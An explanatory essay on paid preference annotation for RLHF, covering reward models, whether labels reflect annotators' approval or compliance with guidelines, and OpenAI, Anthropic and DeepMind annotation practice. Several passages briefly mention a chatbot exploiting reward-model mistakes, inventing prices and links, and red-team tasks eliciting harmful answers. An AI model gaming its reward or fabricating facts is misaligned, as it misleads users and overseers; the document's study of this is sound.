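# Demand characteristics and guideline compliance in paid preference annotation

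## The paid comparison task and what its labels are used for

In preference annotation, a paid worker reads two answers from an AI system to the same request and records which is better. AI companies collect these judgements by the tens of thousands and train chatbots on them through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each judgement is a choice someone makes at work, under instructions and for money, which is distinct from that person's own approval of the answer. The usual shorthand, that the chatbot has learned what people prefer, conflates the two.

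The people who do this work are called annotators. Some are crowdworkers, who signed up through an open online platform, and others are specialists a data vendor has vetted. The requester is the company or researcher who commissions, checks and pays for the labels. A preference label is an annotator's recorded judgement that one AI answer is better than another, or a rating used the same way.

A large language model first learns to predict text. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the result as a document generator, which further training turns into an assistant. RLHF is a large part of that further training. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) reduces it to four steps: annotators rank answers, the requester combines the rankings where several people ranked the same answers, engineers fit a scoring model to the result, and they train the chatbot against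 the scores. Requesters collect comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer and because, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

### One comparison, from the annotator's chair

The case below is invented, but its procedure mostly follows *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected more than 40,000 comparisons for the chip company NVIDIA from over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, and published their guidelines in full.

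An annotator reads a user's request and two answers to it. The user has pasted in a poem about a grandfather's boat and wants blunt criticism with no compliments, because the poem goes to a magazine on Friday. Answer A says that the rhymes distort the meaning of four lines, that the last stanza repeats the first, and that no editor is likely to accept the poem as it is. Answer B calls the poem a lovely tribute, dwells on the warmth of the memories, and suggests that one or two of the rhymes might be worth another look. Suppose that what each answer says is accurate and that the two are about the same length.

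The annotator has already read the requester's written guidelines, which in this example rank doing what the user asked first, then accuracy, then clarity. Further down, they include a request for respectful answers. (NVIDIA's real guidelines rank criteria similarly, with overall helpfulness first, and run to several pages.) The annotator may use a search engine to check facts but may not use a language model.

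The annotator then compares the two answers on a six-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The scale has no option for a tie, but annotators can decline to rate a pair if neither answer is valid. They then justify their choice in 10 to 50 words. NVIDIA's guidelines fix the form of the opening sentence and tell annotators to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that", so an annotator who simply liked one answer more has to phrase the justification another way.

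Wang and colleagues used paid annotators from two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Scale AI sets pay rates by project, expertise and local cost of living, and Translated commits to paying active annotators at least their local minimum wage.

Requesters and vendors later check the labels. Three to five people labeled each pair independently for Wang and colleagues, who kept the three labels closest to one another, averaged them, and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points. For an earlier NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), the vendor had at least two people review every annotation and removed the work of annotators whom it considered "untrusted" or who kept disagreeing with the others. Requesters also commonly use gold questions, which are test items whose answers they have fixed in advance. They also track the agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators,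 or an annotator and a researcher, give the same label.

It is easy to read too much into high agreement between annotators. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They attribute the figure partly to strict recruitment and quality control, and partly to filtering out outlying labels and disputed pairs beforehand. In *HelpSteer2*, initial agreement tended to be low and reached 0.706 for helpfulness ratings only after quality checks.

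### From labels to a reward model

A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to give any answer a numerical score. Engineers often build one out of an existing language model. They remove the final layer, which produces the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, set out the standard link between that number and the labels. It is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

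P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

A and B are two answers to the same request, and P(A over B) is the probability that an annotator picks A. r(A) and r(B) are the answers' scores, each computed from the answer and the request, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If the blunt review of the poem scores one point higher than the other answer, the formula gives it a 73% chance of being picked. The chance is 88% with a two-point lead and 95% with a three-point lead.

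In training, engineers know the choices and need the scores, so they adjust the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula, across the whole dataset. If three annotators in four had picked the blunt review, and this pair were the only data, the best fit would put that review ahead by about 1.1 points, the natural logarithm of 3. Real datasets have only a handful of labels per pair, but the scores depend on features of the text that many pairs share, so a choice between reviews of the poem can also shift the score of a blunt review of a business plan.

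Liu and colleagues stress that only differences between scores affect the fit. Scores of 4 and 3 explain the labels exactly as well as 104 and 103. The scale therefore has no zero and no threshold above which people approve of an answer. An annotator who disliked both reviews of the poem, one slightly less than the other, can leave the same label as an annotator who was delighted with the winner. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen answer is often just the less wrong of the two.

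Requesters also discard some information about how strongly annotators prefer one response over another. In Anthropic's early work on RLHF, according to Lambert, annotators chose on an eight-point scale, and the researchers then reduced each choice to a win or loss for training. Wang and colleagues excluded any pair whose average label rounded to zero from reward-model training.

Once the reward model exists, it scores answers that the chatbot generates, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Engineers usually subtract a penalty for straying far from the starting model, because a chatbot trained only to raise its score may exploit the reward model's mistakes. A popular alternative, Direct Preference Optimization, trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, so whatever the labels contain affects the chatbot under both methods.

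Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula means treating each label as a noisy reading of one hidden quantity, r, but the mathematics doesn't determine what r is. Liu and colleagues call it reward, utility and quality in different places, and the name makes no difference for their purposes. If every annotator had picked the answer they thought the company's lawyers would like best, the same software would still run and might fit the labels very well, but it would produce a model of what annotators think lawyers like.

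### Where paid comparisons enter training in 2026

Developers used to rely almost entirely on human labels for this purpose. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the recipe of 2022 and 2023, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, as a single sequence: imitation of written examples, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. There are now two alternatives to human labels. The first is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons. This is much cheaper, and Coyne cites initial studies in which it performed about as well as human feedback or better. By late 2023, the makers of some public datasets were using OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human annotators. The second is automatic checking. Where a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, developers reward correct results directly. According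 to Lambert and Timbers, this kind of large-scale training became the central part of the recipe in 2025.

Neither has replaced human comparisons. Lambert reports in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* that models trained on automatically checked rewards still use large amounts of RLHF. The poem illustrates why, since no program can verify that a criticism was the right one to give. Wang and colleagues make the same argument about engaging stories.

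The companies' own documents support this to varying degrees. The clearest link between paid workers and the comparison task is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, which states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists "human-preference data" without specifying whether it came from paid annotators or users of Google's products. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could have come from people or from models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions vendors and experienced professionals who create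 training data, but not preference labels. These summaries are short forms with broad categories, so the omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using preference labels.

Lambert says it is unknown how much of the preference data behind current models comes from people. Spending offers at least a hint, since Lambert puts a smaller vendor contract, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, at roughly $500,000.

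### What a label might contain

At least five different things could lie behind a vote for one review of the poem over the other.

Approval is the annotator's own favourable attitude to an answer, not a belief about someone else's standard. An annotator who writes poetry and hates false praise picks the blunt review over the gentle one because they would rather receive it. Another annotator, equally sincere, finds the blunt review cruel and picks the gentle one. Whether these clicks express the annotators' attitudes or only report them is a separate question.

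Guideline compliance means labelling by the requester's written rules, whether or not the annotator agrees with them. If the annotator who found the blunt review cruel rereads the guidelines, sees that doing what the user asked comes first, and changes the vote, the label becomes identical to the poet's. Coaching by a vendor may work much like a written rule. In NVIDIA's data, labels from Scale AI's annotators cluster around a clear "better", while those from Translated's cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give firmer verdicts, though they add that Translated's prompts may have been easier.

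When the rules are silent or vague, annotators guess what the requester wants. Demand characteristics are cues from which participants in a study or task infer what the person running it hopes to find. A demand effect is the change in their responses that comes from wanting to satisfy that inferred hope. For example, an annotator who has noticed how polite commercial chatbots are might choose the gentler of two reviews because they think the company wants warmth. Coyne thinks that common instructions encourage this sort of confusion. OpenAI asked the InstructGPT annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and an annotator could interpret those words according to company policy, their own understanding, or community standards. Coyne infers this from the wording and has no data from the annotators.

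Some labels may reflect haste. Survey researchers use the word satisficing for giving an answer that is good enough to move on, without the thought the question requires. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that labelling is similar enough to filling in a web survey for the same shortcuts to appear. Survey respondents tend not to read instructions, and they take more shortcuts as a questionnaire gets longer. Wang and colleagues found a mean of -0.003 on a scale from -3 to 3, which suggests that hurried annotators were not all clicking on the left-hand answer, but choosing at random would produce the same mean. A related problem is the non-attitude, an answer given by someone who holds no opinion on the question, which more time does not necessarily fix. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place annotators' responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine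 preferences.

Finally, the label may record a language model's output. The annotator pastes the poem and both reviews into a chatbot, asks which review is better, and submits its answer. NVIDIA's guidelines prohibit this, and both of its vendors took measures against it, but the resulting label looks the same as any other.

These contents can mix within a dataset, and probably within a single decision, but they don't all distort the scores in the same way. In a made-up example using the poem, 90% of annotators would choose the blunt review on their own judgement, which gives it a lead of 2.2 points in the Bradley-Terry formula. If 40% of the pool starts clicking at random, the blunt review's share falls to 74% and its lead to about 1.0, so this kind of haste weakens the result without reversing it. If the same 40% instead guess that the company wants warmth and all choose the gentle review,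 the blunt review's share falls to 54% and its lead to less than 0.2. Once half the pool guesses that way, the gentle review wins, and the chatbot learns to give gentle reviews even to people who asked it not to.

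## What it would take for a label to express approval

Annotators can choose a gentle review because they like gentle reviews or because they think the company does. Moral philosophers have argued for most of a century about a closely related question, what people are doing when they call something good, and several of their distinctions apply to the annotator's choice.

Suppose the guidelines in the poem example now put a warm tone above everything else, including what the user asked for. Ruth, the poet among the annotators, thinks the blunt review is better but marks the gentle one better because the guidelines require it. Paul, who works from the same guidelines, gives the same label, but finds the blunt review cruel and would have voted for the gentle one anyway.

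### Expressing, reporting and predicting

Someone at a concert can boo, tell a neighbour "I don't like this", or say "the critics will hate this". The boo expresses dislike, and the remark to the neighbour reports it. The remark about the critics predicts dislike in other people, which the speaker may not share. The report is false if the speaker likes the music, and the prediction is false if the critics do. A boo can be insincere but not false, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains, booing expresses an attitude without stating that one has it.

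Ayer (1936), in *Language, Truth and Logic*, built a theory of ethics on this contrast. People can express boredom by saying "I am bored" or by their tone of voice while talking about something else, so expressing a feeling doesn't require asserting that one has it. On this theory, moral language works like the tone of voice. "Stealing money is wrong" has no more factual content than "Stealing money!" said in a tone of horror, and it is neither true nor false. This view, called emotivism, is an early form of expressivism, the family of views on which moral sentences serve to express attitudes.

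Expressivism is easy to confuse with subjectivism, the view that "this is right" states the fact that the speaker approves. Ayer rejects subjectivism because people can admit without contradiction that they sometimes approve of what is wrong, which they couldn't do if "right" meant "I approve of it". Ruth can likewise say "I liked the blunt review more, but the gentle one is better" without contradicting herself. So even a sincere vote for "better" isn't, by its meaning alone, a report of what the annotator liked.

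Ayer also discusses an argument by the philosopher G. E. Moore. If one person calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, and each is only reporting an attitude, both can be telling the truth and they have nothing to dispute. Likewise, if labels were reports of liking, two annotators who gave the poem different labels could both be right, and a requester who discarded one label as an error would be discarding a true statement. Ayer's own view is that people never really argue about values, only about facts, against a background of shared values. Once two people condemn every action of a certain type, whether a particular action belongs to that type is a question of fact.

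When a requester's written guidelines put warmth first, annotators only have to judge which review is warmer, and they can get that right or wrong. Gold questions and agreement rates are then sensible checks of how well annotators apply a value that the requester chose.

Later expressivists disagree with Ayer about which attitude moral language expresses. Hare thought moral judgements were closer to commands than to cries of horror. He took them to be prescriptions that apply to everyone in a similar situation, including the speaker. Gibbard, in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, describes the state of mind that moral judgements express as accepting a system of norms, though only as a first approximation. Simon Blackburn, in his "quasi-realism", tries to show why people may still treat moral judgements as true or false even if they fundamentally express attitudes. If he is right, a requester's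 talk of "correct" labels doesn't settle whether the labels express attitudes or state facts.

The approach isn't confined to morals, though none of these philosophers had poetry reviews in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* lists expressivist accounts of knowledge, probability and what is funny. Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, defends the possibility of mixed theories, on which a judgement both expresses an attitude and states a fact. Paul's click could well be mixed in this way, since it expresses a real dislike of harsh criticism and also applies the guidelines correctly. Ruth's click only applies the guidelines correctly, and the philosophers have several ways to describe it.

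### Saying "better" without meaning it

Hare noticed that people sometimes use "good" and "ought" as if in inverted commas. *Logic, Fact and Representation* (Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1993) quotes his example, "You ought to go and call on the So-and-sos". This can be advice, or it can mean only that a certain set of people would expect a visit, in which case the speaker has made no value judgement. Ayer similarly allows that "wrong" can simply mean that a given society finds something repugnant. Ruth uses "better" in this way, to mean "better by the company's standard".

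Hare thought that words gradually come to be used in inverted commas as standards become fixed, which he called ossification. An annotator might begin by agreeing that warmth matters and, five hundred comparisons later, be matching answers to a rule with no feeling either way. Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that the change can be gradual, since a speaker is either prescribing something or describing it. Rønnow-Rasmussen also asks whether someone can describe a standard in inverted commas and still want people to follow it. If so, an annotator can approve of the gentle review even though they are only applying a rule when they click on it.

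Hare also had a separate category for lip service, where someone praises a thing just because everyone else does. An annotator who picks the warm answer because that seems to be the convention is closer to this case than to Ruth's, since Ruth has a definite rule in mind.

According to Hare's theory, anyone who sincerely assents to a prescription acts on it when the occasion arises. This gives a rough test of whether a label expresses approval. Suppose Ruth, who voted for the gentle review, finishes a poem of her own and wants criticism before sending it off. If she shows it to a blunt friend rather than a gentle one, then by this test her vote didn't express a prescription she accepts. But people often fail to do what they sincerely think they should. An annotator who believes in blunt criticism may still avoid it on a bad day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard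 Mervyn Hare*, Hare at first attributed such failures to psychological incapacity or to an "off-color" use of "ought", and later conceded that different things go wrong in different cases.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described detached statements, in which a speaker gives guidance from a point of view they need not share. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) quotes two of his cases. In one, an Orthodox Jew asks a Catholic friend who is an expert in Rabbinical law what to do, and the friend tells him. In the other, a meat-eater at a dinner party warns a vegetarian friend, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." Neither speaker accepts the standard, but both give real guidance. Ruth is in much the same position as the meat-eater.

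On McBride's own analysis, such guidance places Ruth under only a conditional requirement. She ought to see to it that, if she intends to follow the guidelines, she marks the gentle review as better. She can meet that requirement by marking it that way or by giving up the intention and leaving the project. It doesn't follow that she ought to mark the gentle review as better, because nobody can create a duty just by intending something. McBride's extreme case is a would-be serial killer, who is under a requirement of the same form and plainly has no duty to murder anyone. Ruth's intention gives even less reason to conclude that the gentle review is better.

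*Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* contrasts Raz's category of detached statements with Hare's view that a moral "ought" always expresses the speaker's own attitude, and argues that Raz's idea falters. The dispute matters less for preference labels than for law. If detached statements are impossible, Ruth's label presumably describes the company's standard, as in Hare's inverted-commas use of "ought", and it still doesn't express approval.

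In both of Raz's cases, the listener knows that the speaker is detached. The vegetarian, for example, has seen the friend eat steak. This matters a great deal for labels, because an engineer who downloads a file of 40,000 comparisons has no such knowledge of Ruth.

In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman divides the speaker into three roles: the animator, who produces the words; the author, who chose the words and sentiments; and the principal, whose position the words establish. In ordinary talk, one person usually fills all three roles. Someone who reads a deposition aloud or interprets a speech is the animator, but the position belongs to another person. Sidnell's *Reframing Footing* reports a proposal by the anthropologist Paul Kockelman to extend Goffman's scheme from speech to all human action, which would include an annotator's click.

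Ruth is the animator of the label. She and the requester share authorship, because she writes the justification but the requester chose the standard and, under guidelines like NVIDIA's, also dictates how the justification opens. The principal is the company. But for Goffman, a principal is always a person acting in some capacity, and people can change capacities. Ruth may sincerely stand behind the label as an annotator, ready to defend it to a supervisor as the right application of the guidelines, even though she disowns it as a reader of poems.

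### Coyne's three roles for annotators

Whether Ruth has done anything wrong depends on what the requester wanted annotators for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case themselves, and should answer as they think the designers would. In the evidence role, they tell designers something the designers don't know, either about the facts or about what a community believes and values. In the authority role, annotators are entitled to decide some questions because they are a fair sample of the public, and the designers have reason to accept their decisions even when they disagree.

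Each role calls for a different way of running the project. The table sets out Coyne's recommendations, with the questions adapted to the poem.

| Role | Whom to select | A suitable question | How to check labels | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which review best fits company policy? | Gold questions, or agreement between annotators | Usually one verdict per pair, with disagreement treated as noise |
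| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Which review is right about the rhymes? | Agreement between annotators | Usually one verdict per pair |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of the community | Which review would most people find rude? | Neither gold questions nor agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Should the chatbot be allowed to be this blunt? | Neither gold questions nor agreement | By whatever rule is fair, perhaps majority vote |

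The case for combining annotators' answers to a factual question into a single verdict goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If five annotators each have a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. When annotators guess what the requester wants, their mistakes tend not to be independent. If all five have noticed that commercial chatbots are polite, they may well make the same mistake, and then a majority of five is no more reliable than one person.

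When a requester wants to measure a community's views, disagreement is part of the finding. If 60% of people find the blunt review rude, the correct result is 60%, and reporting only "rude" leaves out the other 40%. Coyne connects this to the worry that RLHF ignores minorities, since requesters who remove outliers or average them away treat a difference in values as noise.

Coyne argues that most mixtures of these roles fail. Authority and extension are inconsistent, because a body that the designers picked for agreement, coached with examples and overruled when it disagreed has no independence. Extension and evidence usually have different targets, except when the designers want only to track the truth or the community's views, since an annotator can then serve the designers by ignoring their opinions. Authority and evidence combine most easily. Coyne borrows the philosopher David Estlund's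 example of juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to get things right and because of how the court selected the jurors.

One resulting failure is self-defeat, in which parts of the same project conflict, as when a company asks annotators for community standards and then drops those who disagree with the designers. Another is fragmentation, in which vague instructions produce a mixture of company policy and private opinion. A third is misattribution, in which a company's public description of its labels doesn't match how it produced them. Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT project under extension and Anthropic's early RLHF work under evidence, and finds minor cases of self-defeat in both.

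### Why compliance might be no defect at all

In the extension role, Ruth's label is right, and so is the label of a colleague who finds nothing in the guidelines about poems and makes a good guess at what the company would want. Working out what the requester hopes for would spoil a psychology experiment, but it is the annotator's whole job in this role. Ruth would contaminate the data if she let her private taste for harsh criticism affect her labels.

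There are good reasons to run annotation this way. Whether a chatbot should be warm or blunt is largely a matter of style, and Coyne recommends the extension role for style, arguing that no objective fact settles it and that developers have a legitimate interest in how their own products talk. Extension also keeps responsibility with the company, which can't easily blame annotators for preferences it told them to apply. Annotators don't deserve blame for following guidelines they disagree with, just as interpreters don't for translating speeches they disagree with. Annotators also have no obvious claim to decide these questions themselves. Nobody elected them, and people who sign up with a data vendor are not a random sample of humanity. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has any authority just from being an annotator.

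This defence works for a company that claims only that its chatbot follows company policy. Even then, annotators have to guess correctly what the company wants. In the original version of the poem example, the guidelines put the user's request first, so an annotator who guessed that the company wanted warmth would have been wrong. Gold questions catch such errors only on the test items.

The defence fails altogether if the company wants to learn something from annotators, such as which review people would rather receive. Ruth can then help only if she stops guessing and votes for the blunt one. If all the annotators vote for what they think the company believes people like, the company learns only what annotators think it believes.

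### What is lost when such labels pass for human values

Suppose 1,000 annotators from dozens of countries apply the warmth rule perfectly. A company could truthfully report that all 1,000 compared the reviews and marked the gentle one better. But the result would be no better evidence of what people value than the memo in which somebody decided that warmth comes first, and adding another 10,000 annotators wouldn't change that.

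The company also loses the chance to find out that it is mistaken. In the extension role, as Coyne points out, designers who disagree with a label have no reason not to overrule it. That is reasonable when the label was only meant to copy their own view, but it means they cannot learn from such labels, however many they collect, that their view is unpopular or harmful.

Coyne worries most about companies that advertise their labels as the judgement of experts or the public while controlling those labels through rules and checks. Such a company appears to hand over part of the responsibility for what its chatbot does, but keeps nearly all of it. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". If warm reviews turn out to mislead people about their work, the company that wrote the rule has a poor excuse in saying that this is what people preferred.

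Someone might reply that Ruth accepted the rule, because she took the project freely, read the guidelines, and applied them. If accepting a rule at work amounts to approving of it, the labels indirectly express human values.

Gibbard, as Sinnott-Armstrong quotes him, defines accepting a norm as whatever state of mind gives rise to two things. The person tends to avow the norm in unconstrained discussion, where people have relaxed their self-censorship, and the norm governs what the person does and feels. Ruth follows the warmth rule on shift, but over dinner with other poets she would call it a bad rule, and she would drop it the day the project ended. Even her obedience may not count as governance in Gibbard's sense, because she obeys for pay, and Gibbard requires the influence to come from working out with others what to do.

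Ruth does accept a different norm, and might happily say so at dinner, which is that anyone paid to apply a rulebook should apply it. People can hold that norm alongside almost any opinion of the rulebook. By accepting it, Ruth expresses approval of honest work, which is a human value, but the norm has nothing to do with how to review a poem.

Sinnott-Armstrong raises two problems for Gibbard's account. Students often avow extreme views just to see whether they can defend them, so avowal can occur without acceptance. Someone can also believe it is a duty to declare betting income to the tax office but feel no motivation to do it, so a norm can fail to govern someone who believes in it. The account still suggests where to look for approval. Answering a question on the requester's own platform while hoping for more work is far from unconstrained discussion. An anonymous interviewer with no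 link to the vendor could get closer to that.

An annotator can accept a rule at work and also approve of it, as Paul does. Others may accept a rule first and come to approve of it as they apply it. But accepting a rule is not the same as approving of it, and you can't tell from the label which annotators do both.

### Two annotators and one number

A small model shows why the labels can't settle this. Suppose the guidelines are now vague, so that annotators have to decide for themselves, and let two things influence the choice:

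pull towards an answer = w1 × own approval + w2 × guess at the requester's wish

Positive numbers favour the answer in question and negative numbers count against it. The weights w1 and w2 measure how much each consideration matters to the annotator. The pull replaces the difference in scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the chance of choosing the answer is 1/(1 + exp(-pull)).

Ruth approves of the blunt review, at +1, but guesses that the company strongly dislikes bluntness, at -2. With both weights at 0.5, the pull is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (-2) = -0.5, and Ruth has a 38% chance of choosing the blunt review. Paul mildly disapproves of it, at -1, and makes no guess about the company, which counts as 0. With the same weights, Paul's pull is also -0.5, so he has the same 38% chance of choosing it.

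A reward model trained on labels from people like Ruth, who like the blunt review, would put it half a point behind. So would one trained on labels from people like Paul, who don't like it. With these weights, any approval and guess that add up to -1 give the same result. For example, an annotator might strongly approve of blunt criticism, at +3, but think that the company strongly dislikes it, at -4.

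Collecting more labels doesn't tell a requester which kind of annotator produced the 38%. With 10,000 independent labels, the requester could only estimate that figure to within about one percentage point. Written justifications might have helped, but guidelines like NVIDIA's discourage the first-person sentences that would reveal which kind of annotator Ruth is. Requesters could ask annotators directly what they like, but the same guess about the requester can also shape their answers.

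Changing one influence while leaving the other alone can separate Ruth from Paul. Suppose the requester announces that the company has no view on bluntness, and everyone believes it. Ruth's guess goes to 0, her pull rises to +0.5, and her chance of choosing the blunt review rises to 62%. Paul stays at 38%. The one-point shift in Ruth's pull measures how much her guess had been contributing. It doesn't show whether she had made a strong guess and given it little weight or a weak guess and given it a lot, but a requester who only wants to know how much of the label was approval doesn't need that.

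It is hard to get annotators to believe the announcement and read nothing more into it. Some may take "we have no view, just be honest" as a hint that the company wants more bluntness. If Ruth does, and her guess moves to +1 instead of 0, her chance of choosing the blunt review rises to 73%, and the requester will overestimate how much she likes it.

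## What companies' instructions ask for and what annotators say they do

The requester's instructions show what an annotator had to judge, though a preference label can't show whether the annotator privately disagrees with it. Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind published unusually full accounts of their annotation work, with excerpts from the instructions. The models they trained are long obsolete, but the accounts are still useful because the three companies defined "better" for annotators in quite different ways.

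### OpenAI's annotators as stand-ins for researchers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early OpenAI project in which annotators at Scale AI worked from written instructions and about 100 example comparisons from the researchers. The annotators and the researchers still agreed poorly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that the resulting model wrote summaries that the annotators rated highly but the researchers thought were fairly bad. The annotators may simply have preferred different summaries, but OpenAI treated the mismatch as a fault to fix.

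In their project on summarizing Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues defined the goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired annotators because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves, so the annotators had almost exactly the role Coyne calls extension.

Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries and discussed disagreements with a few early annotators before drafting instructions for everyone else. In paid training, new annotators sometimes learned right after making a choice which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers kept annotators who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and fired the lowest performers as the project went on. Annotators could raise difficult cases in a chat room, during office hours, and occasionally in one-on-one video calls.

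The written instructions list six qualities of a good summary, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and give more weight to those near the top. They include no formula for trading one quality against another. The researchers told annotators, "This is something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website", so annotators had to learn the researchers' preferences about these trade-offs from the corrections.

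Annotators seem to have managed to predict researchers' choices. On a subset of comparisons that researchers had also labeled, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so annotators weren't necessarily better than other researchers at predicting a researcher's choice. Over the whole training set, the estimated agreement between annotators and researchers was 73%.

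Researchers' agreement with each other rose to about 95% after they had discussed a comparison. People can evidently come to agree through discussion without starting with the same tastes, and the annotators had plenty of discussion with the people who paid them.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used much the same approach for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing platform Upwork. In the screening test, applicants flagged sensitive texts and ranked sets of answers, and the researchers favoured those who matched their own choices about 75% of the time or more. The researchers also graded applicants' answers to sensitive requests and asked them for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to spot offensive speech.

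Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data. For the final evaluations, they told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what they really cared about. An annotator following these instructions could prefer an answer that supplies a fake doctor's note when labeling training data, but prefer a refusal of the same request in the final evaluations.

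The evaluation instructions also tell annotators to ask themselves, in borderline cases, which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task. This comes close to asking which answer they approve of. But the question follows a long set of definitions and trade-off rules, and the phrase "customer assistant" brings to mind how such a person should sound, so an annotator who enjoys sarcasm might still not want it in the answer.

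Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, because the outcome depended on factors such as the size and weight of the cannonball. The researchers' explanation is plausible but untested. If they were right, the answer reflects a rule that annotators applied and is weak evidence that people like hedged answers.

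The researchers acknowledged that the annotators' preferences depended on the instructions, who gave them, and the fact that this was a paid job. They added that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and so indirectly to those of OpenAI. They also called for more study of how different instructions change the labels.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their results held beyond the people they had selected. They hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. In a separate test, they split the original annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and used the models to predict the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for annotators from the groups they had trained on. The annotators'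 choices therefore shared some pattern, which could have come from a widely shared taste in answers or from the effect of the same instructions on everyone.

### Anthropic's looser definition

Anthropic's researchers tried to leave more to the annotators. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. The crowdworkers came from Upwork and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They talked with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two possible answers.

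The crowdworkers wrote the requests themselves, which brings the task closer to approval. InstructGPT's annotators mostly had to infer from a short piece of text what a stranger wanted. Someone who has just asked how to introduce a new dog to the family cat can judge much better which answer helped.

Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing rather than by measuring their agreement with researchers. They guessed that people who wrote well and started interesting conversations would also judge answers well. They hoped to benefit from diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd", but when they chose which crowdworkers to keep working with, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

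The crowdworkers were not entirely free to decide what counted as helpful, because Anthropic linked the basic instructions to a longer page with worked examples. In one, a user asks about the cost of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta and the chatbot invents a price of $317, which crowdworkers must never reward. In another, the chatbot recommends its son Cody as an expert on cats and dogs, and the researchers explain that this is misleading because a chatbot has no son. The chatbot should also be polite and friendly and avoid irrelevant chatter. The researchers talked to selected crowdworkers daily on Slack, a workplace chat service, to discuss difficult cases and suggest things to try.

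The crowdworkers didn't always follow the instructions. The longer page includes a warning that the assistant often invents websites, so crowdworkers should be very suspicious of any link. Yet Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing links that didn't work. Perhaps they liked seeing sources, or didn't bother to click. Written instructions therefore don't prove that the labels reflect compliance with them.

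About half of the first batch of data came from a task in which a preference label means the opposite of approval. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke the model into harmful behavior and, at each turn, to choose the *more harmful* of two answers. The researchers knew to treat the chosen answer as the worse one, so the data was usable. But anyone who saw the choices without the instructions would conclude that crowdworkers preferred toxic language and advice on robbing banks.

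### DeepMind's separate rules

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 short rules for Sparrow, a chatbot that answered factual questions with the help of web searches. The rules included "Do not make statements which are threatening". Crowdworkers considered one rule at a time. They first tried to make Sparrow break the rule and then rated whether it had, from "definitely break" to "definitely follow".

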